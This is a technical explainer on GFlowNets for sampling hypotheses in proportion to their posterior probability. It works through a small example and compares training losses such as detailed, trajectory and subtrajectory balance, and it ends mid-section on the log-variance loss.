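# Generative flow networks and amortized inference for sampling hypotheses

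## Why sampling hypotheses by their probability is hard

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds structured objects, such as molecules, sentences or graphs of cause and effect, one piece at a time. It learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score supplied by the user. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, introduced the method in 2021 to propose varied candidates for new drugs, and soon applied it more generally to sampling hypotheses. If a hypothesis's score is its prior plausibility multiplied by how well it fits the data, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples each hypothesis in proportion to its probability given the data. Statisticians call this sampling from the posterior, and after decades of work it is still difficult for large sets of hypotheses.

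### Bayes' rule and its denominator

Write h for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / Z

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before seeing the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly these data if h is true. P(h | D) is the posterior. For any one hypothesis, the numerator is usually easy to compute because it is the product of the prior and the likelihood. GFlowNet researchers call this product the reward of the hypothesis, R(h). The normalizing constant, Z, makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the sum of R(h) over every hypothesis, so computing even one exact probability requires computing R(h) for all of them.

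For causal graphs, the sum quickly becomes impractical to compute. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. In a causal hypothesis, an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The entry *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists 3 such graphs on two nodes, 25 on three, 543 on four, 29,281 on five, and about 4.18 × 10^18 on ten. A computer that scores a million graphs per second would finish the five-node sum in about 0.03 seconds and the ten-node sum in about 132,000 years. According to *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018), the number of DAGs on 21 nodes roughly equals the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

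*Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* (2012) describes an exact technique that finds the posterior probability of every individual arrow without listing the graphs, in time proportional to d × 2^d for d nodes. It took one second for ten nodes and six minutes for twenty. By the same formula, forty nodes would take around 24 years. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* that the whole distribution can be treated exactly only in limited settings.

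Comparing the probabilities of two hypotheses doesn't require Z, because dividing one posterior by the other cancels Z and leaves R(h₁)/R(h₂). So it is easy to learn that one graph is three times as probable as another, but much harder to learn whether their probabilities are 75% and 25%, or 0.0003% and 0.0001% with the rest spread over millions of graphs that nobody has scored.

### Why the best hypothesis is not enough

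A search for the single most probable hypothesis only has to compare values of R(h), because Z doesn't affect which one is highest. For DAGs even that search is NP-hard, so in practice people settle for heuristics. But if the search succeeds, why consider the other hypotheses?

Sometimes several hypotheses fit the data equally well. *Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis (Deleu, 2025), gives the example of the weather and a barometer. Daily records show that high readings go with good weather, but the graphs "weather → barometer" and "barometer → weather" can fit those records equally well, and more records of the same kind will not show which is right. The two graphs imply different outcomes if someone pushes the needle up by hand. A method that returns only one graph has to choose arbitrarily, and if it chooses "barometer → weather", it will wrongly predict that pushing the needle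 up improves the weather.

Scarce data cause a milder form of the same problem. The top hypothesis may have 2% of the probability while hundreds of slightly worse ones share the other 98% and predict something else. Deleu and colleagues warn that relying on a single graph can lead to poorly calibrated predictions, whose stated probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen.

The Bayesian remedy is to average the predictions of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior. For a new observation x:

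P(x | D) = sum over all h of P(x | h) × P(h | D)

This sum has as many terms as Z, but here we can estimate it by averaging the predictions of N hypotheses drawn from the posterior. The error depends on N, not on how many hypotheses exist. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the graph has an arrow from A to B, a thousand independent samples give the posterior probability with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whether there are 29,281 possible graphs or 10^18. This makes samplers attractive, provided the samples really come from the posterior.

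Deleu notes that averaging over hypotheses by their posterior probability assumes that exactly one hypothesis in the set is true and that the weights express only our uncertainty about which one. In practice, such averages have tended to predict worse than ordinary ensembles of models, perhaps because the set did not contain the true hypothesis, a problem that even a perfect posterior sampler cannot fix.

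### Two established ways round Z

A toy posterior shows how the standard methods work and where they go wrong. Suppose there are three hypotheses in a row, Left, Middle and Right, and one small change turns each into its neighbor. Left and Right have probability 0.495 each, and Middle has 0.01. Left and Right are therefore two modes, or regions of high probability, with a region of low probability between them.

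Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, takes a random walk through the hypotheses. At each step it proposes a small random change to the current hypothesis and compares the rewards. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change that raises the reward, and accepts one that lowers it with probability equal to the new reward divided by the old. Z cancels in that ratio, and in the long run the walk visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior. How long that takes depends on how improbable Middle is. If the walk proposes a step left or right with equal chance, and stays put when the step would take it off the end, it needs 200 steps on average to get from Left to Right. If Middle's probability were one in a million, it would need about two million. Until it reaches Right, the walk appears settled, and its samples make Left look nearly certain. The problem is far worse in spaces with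 many dimensions. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) write in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that moving between small, distant modes can take exponentially more time.

Variational inference replaces the walk with an optimization. One picks a manageable family of distributions q and adjusts its parameters until q is as close as possible to the posterior, p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

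- Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p): the average of log(q(h)/p(h)) over hypotheses drawn from q.
- Forward KL, KL(p ‖ q): the average of log(p(h)/q(h)) over hypotheses drawn from p.

Both are zero when q and p match exactly and positive otherwise. Variational inference normally uses the reverse direction because it is practical to minimize. Substituting R(h)/Z for p(h) turns the reverse KL into the average of log q(h) − log R(h) over samples from q, plus log Z. Since log Z is constant, the rest can be minimized without knowing it, and samples from q are always available because q is the model being trained.

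The two directions penalize different mistakes. Suppose the chosen family cannot reproduce the toy posterior and contains only two candidates, one that concentrates its probability on Left and one that spreads it evenly.

| Candidate q | Left | Middle | Right | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on one mode | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Spreads evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

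Lower is better, so the reverse KL favors the candidate that almost never produces Right, even though Right has half of the posterior probability. The reverse KL averages over q's own samples, which rarely include Right, so the omission adds almost nothing to it. Putting a third of the samples on Middle would add more. The forward KL averages over the posterior, where Right turns up half the time, so it favors the even spread. If q gave Right zero probability, the forward KL would be infinite and the reverse KL only 0.70. This explains why, as Jain and colleagues complain, variational inference tends to drop most modes. A richer family helps because it can bring both divergences to zero, but a network that learns only from its own samples may still never come across Right.

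The obvious fix, minimizing the forward KL, requires averaging over samples from the posterior, which are what we were trying to get.

### Two meanings of "amortized"

Amortized inference does the heavy computation once, when training a network, so that later answers need little computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes an asset by gradually writing off its initial cost (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024, *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*). This definition doesn't specify which questions the network later answers, and researchers use the term for two different savings in computation.

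In one usage, the data stay fixed and training reduces the computation needed for each sample. MCMC may need many steps to reach each new independent sample, whereas a trained sampler builds one from scratch in a few steps. *Action abstractions for amortized sampling* (2024) defines amortized sampling this way, as moving the computation of iterative sampling into the training of the model. This reduces total computation only if enough samples are needed. If training takes as much computation as 10,000 independent MCMC samples, MCMC is more efficient for someone who needs 1,000. A single new observation also changes the reward of every hypothesis, and the network then needs more training.

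In the other usage, one network handles many datasets, taking each as input and returning an approximate posterior for it. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues mention a NASA satellite that measures about a million light spectra a day. Each spectrum poses its own inference problem, so fitting them one by one takes a great deal of computation. This setting also makes it possible to train with the forward KL. We draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate a dataset from it, and train the network to assign that hypothesis a high probability given that dataset. The hypothesis is a true sample from the posterior for the simulated dataset, so we need no separate method for sampling the posterior. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) goes further and trains one network to handle varying priors and likelihoods as well. However, the network outputs a Gaussian,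 which has only one peak and could not represent both Left and Right.

Writers use "amortized" in both senses, often without distinguishing them. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) introduces the task as sampling from one target distribution, then justifies amortization by the reuse of a network across data points. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) says GFlowNets give a "reusable policy" for graph posteriors, which is true if one wants more graphs from the same data. Deleu uses both senses in different chapters. Kim and Zhai (2026), writing outside Bayesian statistics, separate the two most clearly. In *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference*, they call a sampler for one fixed dataset "already amortized" and one that also handles unseen datasets a "double amortization". The distinction matters when reading claims about speed. For example,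 the reward in the 2022 graph sampler of Deleu and colleagues depends on one particular dataset, so training it makes sampling fast only for that dataset's posterior.

Both kinds of amortization move the search for modes into training, where a network may be able to generalize. Jain and colleagues give the example of three known modes at the corners of a grid. A network that has learned the pattern can guess that there might be another mode at the fourth corner, while an MCMC walk makes no use of what its earlier attempts revealed. But if the good hypotheses followed no pattern, the network would have nothing to learn, and Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) concede in *GFlowNet Foundations* that training would then be just as intractable as MCMC. The case for an amortized sampler therefore depends on plausible hypotheses resembling one another in ways a network can learn.

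### From molecules to posteriors

GFlowNets were first developed to design drug-like molecules, not for Bayesian inference. Emmanuel Bengio, Moksh Jain and colleagues introduced them in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). Laboratories can test large batches of candidates, but the score used to choose a batch, such as a simulation of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, only roughly predicts what happens in a patient. If the batch consists of the top-scoring molecule and close variants of it, they may all fail for the same reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a reward, tended to find only one or very few good molecules, which creates this risk. The team therefore trained a network to produce molecules with probability proportional to their reward, so that the batch would include molecules from every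 high-scoring region.

The same recipe applies outside chemistry. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues observed that if the reward is a prior times a likelihood, the network samples from the Bayesian posterior. Instead of producing a diverse batch, it then has to cover every mode of the posterior. Deleu and colleagues put this into practice in 2022 with a sampler that starts from an empty graph and adds one arrow at a time. Others later applied the approach to evolutionary trees and to fine-tuning language models, as described in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026).

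In the talk abstract *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Yoshua Bengio hoped that scaling up GFlowNets would let neural networks discover explanatory theories and make Bayesian predictions from them. Scientist AI, his design for an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, needs this kind of sampler because its predictions should draw on many competing explanations in proportion to their posterior probability. If the sampler missed a plausible explanation, the system would be overconfident in the others.

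## Describing hypotheses as objects built step by step

Before training a GFlowNet, its designer must decide how to build a hypothesis out of smaller pieces. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) illustrate this with a Lego boat. The builder starts with nothing, adds one block at a time, and at some point stops and shows the result. For causal graphs the blocks are arrows, and for molecules they are atoms or larger fragments.

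### Partial objects, steps and stopping

Building a hypothesis in steps replaces one very hard random choice with many easy ones. Deleu compares this to a Galton board, an upright board of pins through which beads fall into a row of bins. Each bead bounces left or right at every pin with equal probability, and together the beads form a bell curve across the bins.

Smaller steps are easier to learn, but building each object takes more of them. With the largest possible step, the empty object could become any finished one at once, but choosing that step correctly would require knowing the whole posterior, which is the original problem.

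The partial objects don't have to be valid on their own. Deleu points out that a GFlowNet can pass through half-built molecules that could not physically exist, whereas an MCMC walk has to turn one valid molecule into another at every move. However, every hypothesis worth considering must be reachable by some sequence of steps, or the sampler will never produce it. In the standard setup, the steps never lead back to an earlier partial object, so building always ends. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) extends the definitions to steps that can form cycles.

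Building stops when the sampler picks an exit action or when the object meets a fixed condition, such as having exactly ten pieces. With an exit action, a complete hypothesis can also be an intermediate step toward a larger one. The designer also needs a positive reward for every finished object, which for Bayesian inference is the prior times the likelihood.

### A worked example

Suppose an outcome has two candidate causes, a and b, and we know that at least one of them matters. The hypotheses are {a}, {b} and {a,b}, with rewards 1, 2 and 3. The rewards sum to Z = 6, so the posterior probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. We can solve this case by hand to see what a neural network would have to learn.

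The sampler starts from the empty set, ∅, adds one cause at a time, and may stop at any set except the empty one. The partial objects and the steps between them form the construction graph. It is a directed acyclic graph, as a causal graph is, but its nodes are sets of causes and its arrows are building steps. A trajectory is one complete route through it, from the empty set to stopping. There are four:

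- add a, stop
- add b, stop
- add a, add b, stop
- add b, add a, stop

The last two both produce {a,b}.

We can picture pouring 6 units of water into the construction graph at the empty set, with 1 unit draining out at {a}, 2 at {b} and 3 at {a,b}. The flow, F(s), is the amount that passes through the partial object s. No water is added or lost along the way, so the amount entering each set equals the amount leaving it, including what drains out there. GFlowNet researchers call this condition flow matching.

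Flow matching alone doesn't settle how much of the 3 units at {a,b} should arrive through {a} and how much through {b}. The backward policy, P_B, settles it. Given a partial object, it assigns a probability to each of the smaller objects from which the sampler could have built it. A uniform backward policy treats them all equally, so 1.5 units arrive from {a} and 1.5 from {b}. The other flows follow if we work back from the end:

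F({a,b}) = 3

F({a}) = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5

F({b}) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5

F(∅) = 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 = Z

To build objects, the sampler uses the forward policy, P_F, which picks each next step with probability equal to that step's share of the outflow:

| Current set | Add a | Add b | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 2.5/6 = 5/12 | 3.5/6 = 7/12 | not allowed |
| {a} | – | 1.5/2.5 = 3/5 | 1/2.5 = 2/5 |
| {b} | 1.5/3.5 = 3/7 | – | 2/3.5 = 4/7 |
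| {a,b} | – | – | 1 |

The probabilities of sampling {a}, {b} and {a,b} all match the posterior. Multiplying the step probabilities along each trajectory gives 5/12 × 2/5 = 1/6 for {a} and 7/12 × 4/7 = 1/3 for {b}. Two trajectories lead to {a,b}, and their probabilities add up to 5/12 × 3/5 + 7/12 × 3/7 = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

This works for any construction graph. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that if inflow equals outflow everywhere, the sampler passes through each partial object s with probability F(s)/Z and produces each finished object x with probability R(x)/Z. In the example, 42% of runs pass through {a}, but only 17% stop there. The forward policy depends only on the current set, not on the order in which the network added the causes. In realistic problems, the construction graph is far too large to work through backward, so the network has to learn from sampled trajectories instead.

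### The path-counting bias

GFlowNets were a response to an error that arises when several building orders lead to the same object. An obvious sampler design gives each partial object a value equal to the total reward of everything that can be built from it, then chooses steps in proportion to those values. If {a}, {b} and {a,b} have rewards 1, 2 and 3, the total reward is 6. The sampler can finish with {a} or {a,b} from {a}, so the value of {a} is 1 + 3 = 4. Similarly, the value of {b} is 2 + 3 = 5. The two values add up to 9 instead of 6 because both include the reward of {a,b}.

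The sampler then adds a first with probability 4/9 and goes on to add b with probability 3/4, or adds b first with probability 5/9 and goes on to add a with probability 3/5. Each route has probability 1/3, so the sampler produces {a,b} two-thirds of the time.

| Hypothesis | Reward | Building orders | Posterior | Tree-based sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| {b} | 2 | 1 | 2/6 | 2/9 |
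| {a,b} | 3 | 2 | 3/6 | 6/9 |

This method treats the construction graph as a tree, in which every route ends at a different object. Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues shows that if n(x) building orders lead to x, the sampler produces x with probability proportional to n(x) × R(x). Deleu shows that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards varied behavior as well as high scores, has the same bias when applied naively. The bias also affects predictions. The posterior probability that a matters is 4/6, or 67%, but the tree-based sampler would give 7/9, or 78%.

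The error grows quickly with the size of the object. A set of k causes can be built in k! orders, which is 2 for two causes, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. If a one-cause hypothesis and a ten-cause hypothesis had the same reward, the tree-based sampler would produce the second about 3.6 million times as often. The k arrows of a causal graph can also be added in k! orders, because removing arrows from a graph without loops never creates a loop. Priors usually favor simple hypotheses, but this bias toward larger ones can easily overwhelm that preference. Longer training wouldn't help, since it would only bring the sampler closer to the wrong distribution.

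The backward policy removes the bias by dividing an object's reward among the orders in which it can be built, whereas the tree-based method assigns the full reward to each order. In the example, each of the two orders for building {a,b} receives 1.5 units of reward instead of 3.

### Symmetric objects

A similar mistake can occur when different steps lead to the same object but the software treats the results as different. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) gives the example of a graph with three interchangeable nodes. Attaching a fourth node to any of them produces the same graph, so there are three ways to take this step but only one way to undo it. If the software counts the three as separate outcomes, the flow along this step becomes three times too large.

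Kim, Lee and Oh (2025) showed in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* that a GFlowNet that builds graphs node by node and ignores their symmetries produces each graph with probability proportional to its reward divided by its number of symmetries. A graph's symmetries are the ways to relabel its nodes that leave it unchanged, so a triangle has six. In one test, the sampler connected six identical nodes, and each of the 112 possible connected graphs had a reward of 1. The uncorrected network learned a Z of 26,706 instead of 112. This is close to 26,704, the number of connected graphs on six numbered nodes, so the network had in effect counted each numbering as a separate object.

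Multiplying each finished graph's reward by its number of symmetries corrects the bias. An equivalent correction brought the learned Z in this test to 112. When the sampler builds molecules from ready-made fragments, the bias is reversed and favors symmetric fragments, because they offer many equivalent places to attach the next one. Kim and colleagues counted 5,220 cyclohexane rings among 5,000 molecules from an uncorrected sampler, compared with 1,042 after correction.

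More than half of the molecules in ZINC250k, a common chemistry dataset, have symmetries of this kind. Causal graphs mostly avoid the problem because their nodes have names. "Weather → barometer" and "barometer → weather" have the same shape, but they are different hypotheses and should count separately.

### Sharpened and learned rewards

People who use GFlowNets to search for good objects often raise the reward to a power, β, and train the network to produce x with probability proportional to R(x)^β. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), which searches for fast ways to order a program's operations on hardware, explains why. When the reward was the speedup itself, finding very fast schedules took a prohibitive number of samples, because a schedule twice as fast as an ordinary one comes up only twice as often, and ordinary schedules can vastly outnumber it.

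In the running example, β = 2 changes the rewards from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 9, which raises the probability of {a,b} from 50% to 64%. With β = 8 it is 96%. That's useful for someone who wants the best hypothesis, but the samples no longer come from the posterior. If the observations are independent, squaring the likelihood has the same effect as counting every observation twice, and squaring the prior gives even more weight to hypotheses that were already likely. The samples are then more concentrated than the data justify, so calibrated predictions require β = 1.

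One network can serve both purposes if it takes β as an input. *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) describes training such a network at fairly low values of β and then querying it at higher ones, to find objects that score better than any in the training data.

Sharpening is riskier when the reward is only an estimate. In the original work on molecules, the reward came from a proxy, a model that predicts laboratory results and is retrained as new results arrive. Even a perfect GFlowNet reproduces the proxy's errors. Without sharpening, if the proxy gives a poor molecule twice its correct score, the sampler produces it about twice as often as it should. At β = 8, the same error multiplies the molecule's weight by 256.

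### Fixed and learned backward policies

The uniform backward policy in the worked example was a free choice. Suppose instead that {a,b} always comes from {a}. All 3 of its units of flow then pass through {a}, so F({a}) = 4 and F({b}) = 2. The sampler adds a first with probability 4/6, then adds b with probability 3/4, so it again produces {a,b} half the time. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues proved that the rewards and a backward policy together determine exactly one flow in which each step depends only on the current partial object. Any backward policy therefore gives a correct sampler if training succeeds, but some make the forward policy much harder to learn.

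*Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the options for the backward policy. Besides the uniform policy, one option gives all complete building orders of an object the same probability. This encourages exploration, and it has helped more with small molecules than with more regular problems. The backward policy can also be learned. *Trajectory balance* (2022) trains it together with the forward policy, which can speed up training but can also make it less stable. Gritsaev and colleagues instead keep adjusting the backward policy to make the forward policy's own trajectories more probable, and their method converged faster in complex environments.

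The order in which an object is built can affect whether training converges. Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets*, tested this on strings that end in checksums, symbols that the earlier symbols almost completely determine through simple arithmetic. A sampler that fills in the earlier symbols first only has to do the arithmetic, while one that starts with the checksums has to find symbols that fit them. When the order was fixed in advance to put the earlier symbols first, all ten runs converged, after about 8,600 training iterations on average. With random fixed orders, two out of ten converged. With a uniform backward policy, which forces the network to handle every possible order, none converged within 100,000 iterations.

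When the network had to learn the order, four out of five runs converged, and the average was about 68,000 iterations, counting the failed run as 100,000. Training also required several extra techniques, including a penalty that pushes the backward policy toward one consistent order. On Sudoku puzzles, learning the order was no faster than using a fixed one. It is probably better to use a sensible order if one is already known, so learning the order makes more sense when none is.

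A theorem by Brunswic (2026), in *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows*, helps explain why the choice of backward policy affects training so much. Suppose we take a finished object, dismantle it step by step with a fixed backward policy, jump to another finished object chosen in proportion to its reward, and repeat. This is a random walk over partial objects. Brunswic proved that the more slowly the walk mixes, meaning the longer its position depends on where it started, the flatter the training loss is near the correct flow and the slower the convergence that the theory can guarantee. So although a trained GFlowNet draws samples without waiting for a random walk to mix, its training is still affected by how fast this walk mixes. The backward policy influences that speed, much as the choice of which changes to propose influences how fast an MCMC walk mixes.

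## Choosing a training objective

When a construction graph is too large to solve by hand, a neural network estimates the flows and gradient descent improves the estimates. The training objective, or loss, measures how wrong they are. Each of the main losses takes two quantities that would be equal in a correct flow and squares the logarithm of their ratio, so it is zero when they are equal and grows as the ratio moves away from 1. The losses differ mainly in how much of a trajectory each comparison covers.

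Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues chose logarithms because flows near the empty object can be exponentially larger than flows near the finished objects. With plain squared differences, overestimating a flow of one million by 1% would give a loss of 100,000,000, while overestimating a flow of 1 by 50% would give a loss of 0.25. With logarithms, the losses would be about 0.0001 and 0.16.

### From one partial object to a whole trajectory

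The original loss, flow matching, checks one partial object at a time. The network outputs a flow for every building step, and the loss at a partial object s is

L_FM(s) = (log [flow into s / flow out of s])²

If building can stop at s, the outflow includes the reward of s. Suppose an untrained network assigns a flow of 1 to every step between sets in the worked example. Then 1 unit enters {a} and 2 units leave it, one toward {a,b} and one as reward, so the loss at {a} is (log 1/2)², or about 0.48. In the correct flow, 2.5 units enter and 2.5 leave, and the loss is zero. The drawback is that computing the inflow requires the network to evaluate every partial object one step before s, and a causal graph with 20 arrows has 20 of these.

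Detailed balance, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in *GFlowNet Foundations*, avoids that sum by checking one step. There are two ways to calculate the flow along a step from s to s′. It is the share of s's flow that goes to s′, and it is also the share of the flow at s′ that came from s. The loss compares them:

L_DB(s → s′) = (log [F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) / (F(s′) × P_B(s | s′))])²

In the correct flow, the flow along the step from {a} to {a,b} is 2.5 × 3/5 = 1.5 when computed forward and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 when computed backward. The network now outputs the flow through each partial object, the forward policy and, unless the designer fixes it, the backward policy. For a finished object, the reward replaces the flow.

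If we multiply the detailed balance conditions for every step of a complete trajectory τ, each intermediate flow appears once on both sides and cancels. Only the two ends remain:

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory, and P_B(τ | x) is the product of the backward probabilities from the finished object x to the empty one. Whitammer and colleagues turned this condition into a loss in *Trajectory balance*:

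L_TB(τ) = (log [Z_θ × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ | x))])²

Z_θ is the network's current estimate of the normalizing constant. It is a single number, so the network no longer has to output a flow for every partial object.

We can also multiply the conditions over just part of a trajectory, from any partial object s_m to a later one s_n. The flows at the two ends of the stretch remain:

F(s_m) × P_F(s_m → … → s_n) = F(s_n) × P_B(s_m → … → s_n)

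This is subtrajectory balance. A stretch of one step gives detailed balance, and a stretch that covers the complete trajectory gives trajectory balance.

| Loss | What it checks | What the network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | One partial object | The flow along every step |
| Detailed balance | One step | F(s), P_F and P_B |
| Trajectory balance | A complete trajectory | Z, P_F and P_B |
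| Subtrajectory balance | Any stretch of a trajectory | F(s), P_F and P_B |

### Trajectory balance in the worked example

Suppose an untrained sampler chooses uniformly among the allowed steps and its estimate of Z is 1. It adds a with probability 1/2, then adds b with probability 1/2, and must then stop. The left side of the condition is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The reward of {a,b} is 3 and the uniform backward policy gives this order probability 1/2, so the right side is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The loss is (log(0.25/1.5))², or about 3.21. After successful training, Z is 6 and the two steps have probabilities 5/12 and 3/5, so the left side is also 1.5 and the loss is zero.

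In the untrained case, the logarithm is −1.79 before squaring. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) interpret a negative value to mean that the sampler produces this trajectory too rarely, given the current guess of Z, and a positive value to mean that it does so too often.

Zero loss on every trajectory guarantees that the sampler produces each object with probability proportional to its reward. This follows from summing the condition over all the trajectories that lead to a finished object x. The left side becomes Z_θ times the total probability of producing x. The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities cover every way of dismantling x and so add up to 1. The sampler therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z_θ. Since these probabilities must add up to 1 over all objects, Z_θ must equal the sum of the rewards, Z.

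The guarantee requires zero loss on all trajectories, while training only lowers the average loss on the trajectories it samples. Dall'Antonia and colleagues point out that a sampler could lower this average either by correcting the imbalances or by avoiding the trajectories where they are large. Standard training rules out avoidance by treating the sampling distribution as fixed when it computes each gradient. Their method adds a term that makes trajectories with negative values more likely, and it converged faster than existing approaches on standard benchmarks. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* that, for the first three losses, a small average loss limits the sampling error, but only if the training trajectories cover the places where the flows disagree.

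### Fast credit or steady updates

All these losses have the same correct solutions, but training converges to them at different speeds depending on the loss. In most problems the reward is given only when the object is finished, and the difficulty is determining which earlier steps led to it, which reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

Losses that check one object or one step pass credit back slowly. For example, if the sampler finishes a 60-step peptide (a short protein) and receives an unexpectedly high reward, detailed balance first corrects the flow just before the last step. Each later update can carry the correction one step further back. If the network stored every flow separately, the reward would take about 60 updates to affect the first choice. In practice the delay is shorter, because a neural network shares parameters between partial objects, so a correction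 near the end also changes its estimates near the beginning.

Trajectory balance adjusts every step of the trajectory at once, but its updates are noisier. In the untrained example, a trajectory that starts by adding *a* has a log-ratio of −1.39 if the sampler then stops and −1.79 if it goes on to add *b*. The correction to the first step therefore depends on a random later choice, and it can vary a great deal when there are hundreds of them. Under detailed balance, the correction to the first step depends only on the current estimates of the flows at ∅ and {*a*} and on the policies between them. This correction is steadier, but it keeps pushing the first step in the wrong direction as long as the estimate for {*a*} is wrong. Detailed balance therefore has lower variance but higher bias than trajectory balance.

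### The 2022 comparison

Whitammer and colleagues compared the first three losses on four tasks. The simplest was a grid with high rewards near its corners and low rewards between them. They used a 64 × 64 grid and a four-dimensional grid with sides of 8. Both have 4,096 cells, but the first has longer trajectories. All three losses eventually reached the same accuracy. Detailed balance and trajectory balance tended to reach it faster than flow matching, and trajectory balance was slightly faster than detailed balance in four dimensions.

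The second task was to assemble molecules from ready-made fragments in at most eight steps, with a reward that estimates how tightly each molecule binds to a protein. There are about 10^16 possible molecules, so the team couldn't compare the full distributions. Instead, they measured the correlation between log reward and log sampling probability on a fixed set of test molecules. The correlation was significantly higher with trajectory balance than with either of the other losses. Trajectory balance also ran up to five times faster than flow matching, mostly because it doesn't have to evaluate every possible predecessor.

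In the third task, the sampler wrote 120-bit strings from left to right, and the reward was higher for strings close to any of 60 hidden targets. The team varied the number of bits added per step from 1 to 10, which shortened the trajectories from 120 steps to 12. Trajectory balance gave the best correlation at every setting. Flow matching improved as the trajectories got shorter, although having more actions to choose from at each step hurt it. This improvement fits the explanation that flow matching passes credit back slowly.

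The fourth task was to design peptides of up to 60 amino acids that kill microbes, with a classifier's prediction as the reward. From 2,048 samples per method, the team kept the 100 with the highest reward. With trajectory balance, these had a mean reward of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for flow matching, 0.79 and 0.80 for two reinforcement learning methods, and 0.75 for MCMC. They also differed from one another by an average of 18.4 edits, compared with 12.6 for the next best method.

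The paper recommended trajectory balance as the default for future work. These results justify that for searching, but they are weaker evidence about sampling from a posterior. The peptide test looked only at the best 5% of samples, and the team had cubed the reward. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) also points out that the correlation can be perfect even when the sampler produces low-reward objects far too often.

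### Checking every stretch

Subtrajectory balance, from *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022), tries to assign credit quickly with less noise. It computes the loss on every stretch of each sampled trajectory and averages the results, weighting a stretch of length k in proportion to λ^k. As λ approaches zero, only single steps count and the method becomes detailed balance, while a very large λ turns it into trajectory balance.

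A trajectory of 237 steps has 28,203 contiguous stretches, but handling them all takes less compute than it might seem, because the network evaluates each partial object only once and the rest is simple arithmetic on its outputs.

To test whether subtrajectory balance reduced noise, the team compared updates computed from 64 trajectories with updates computed from 1,024 on a small grid. Detailed balance gave the most consistent updates and trajectory balance the least. In the middle of training, subtrajectory balance's small-batch updates were closer to trajectory balance's large-batch updates than trajectory balance's own small-batch updates were. Some bias was therefore worth accepting, because the reduction in noise outweighed the error that the bias added.

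On the hardest grids, where the reward between the corners was only 0.0001, trajectory balance missed some modes on every grid larger than 8 × 8, while subtrajectory balance still performed well. The team also repeated the peptide task and added a longer one, designing fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids. The table gives the mean reward of the top 100 samples and the average edit distance between them, over three runs. Flow matching and detailed balance share a row because they are equivalent when each object can be built in only one way.

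| Loss | Peptides: reward | Peptides: diversity | Proteins: reward | Proteins: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.96 | 42.2 | 1.18 | 204.4 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.90 | 31.4 | 0.76 | 204.3 |
| Flow matching / detailed balance | 0.78 | 12.6 | 0.30 | 190.2 |

The advantage was larger on the longer sequences, as the noise explanation predicts. The peptide result is less convincing. Trajectory balance scored 0.85 on that task in the earlier paper, so its scores in the two papers differ by almost as much as the two losses differ here. Differences in tuning could account for much of the gap between the losses.

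Later tests have been less favorable. In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) trained samplers to build sets one element at a time and counted how many distinct high-reward sets they found with each loss. The average was 24.8 with detailed balance, 23.2 with trajectory balance and 20.0 with subtrajectory balance. Given the spread between runs, the three losses performed about equally well.

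### Removing the learned Z

Trajectory balance has to learn Z along with the policy, and a bad guess of Z can swamp everything else. The log-variance loss, also called VarGrad, gets rid of it. For each trajectory, we compute the ratio

w(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ)

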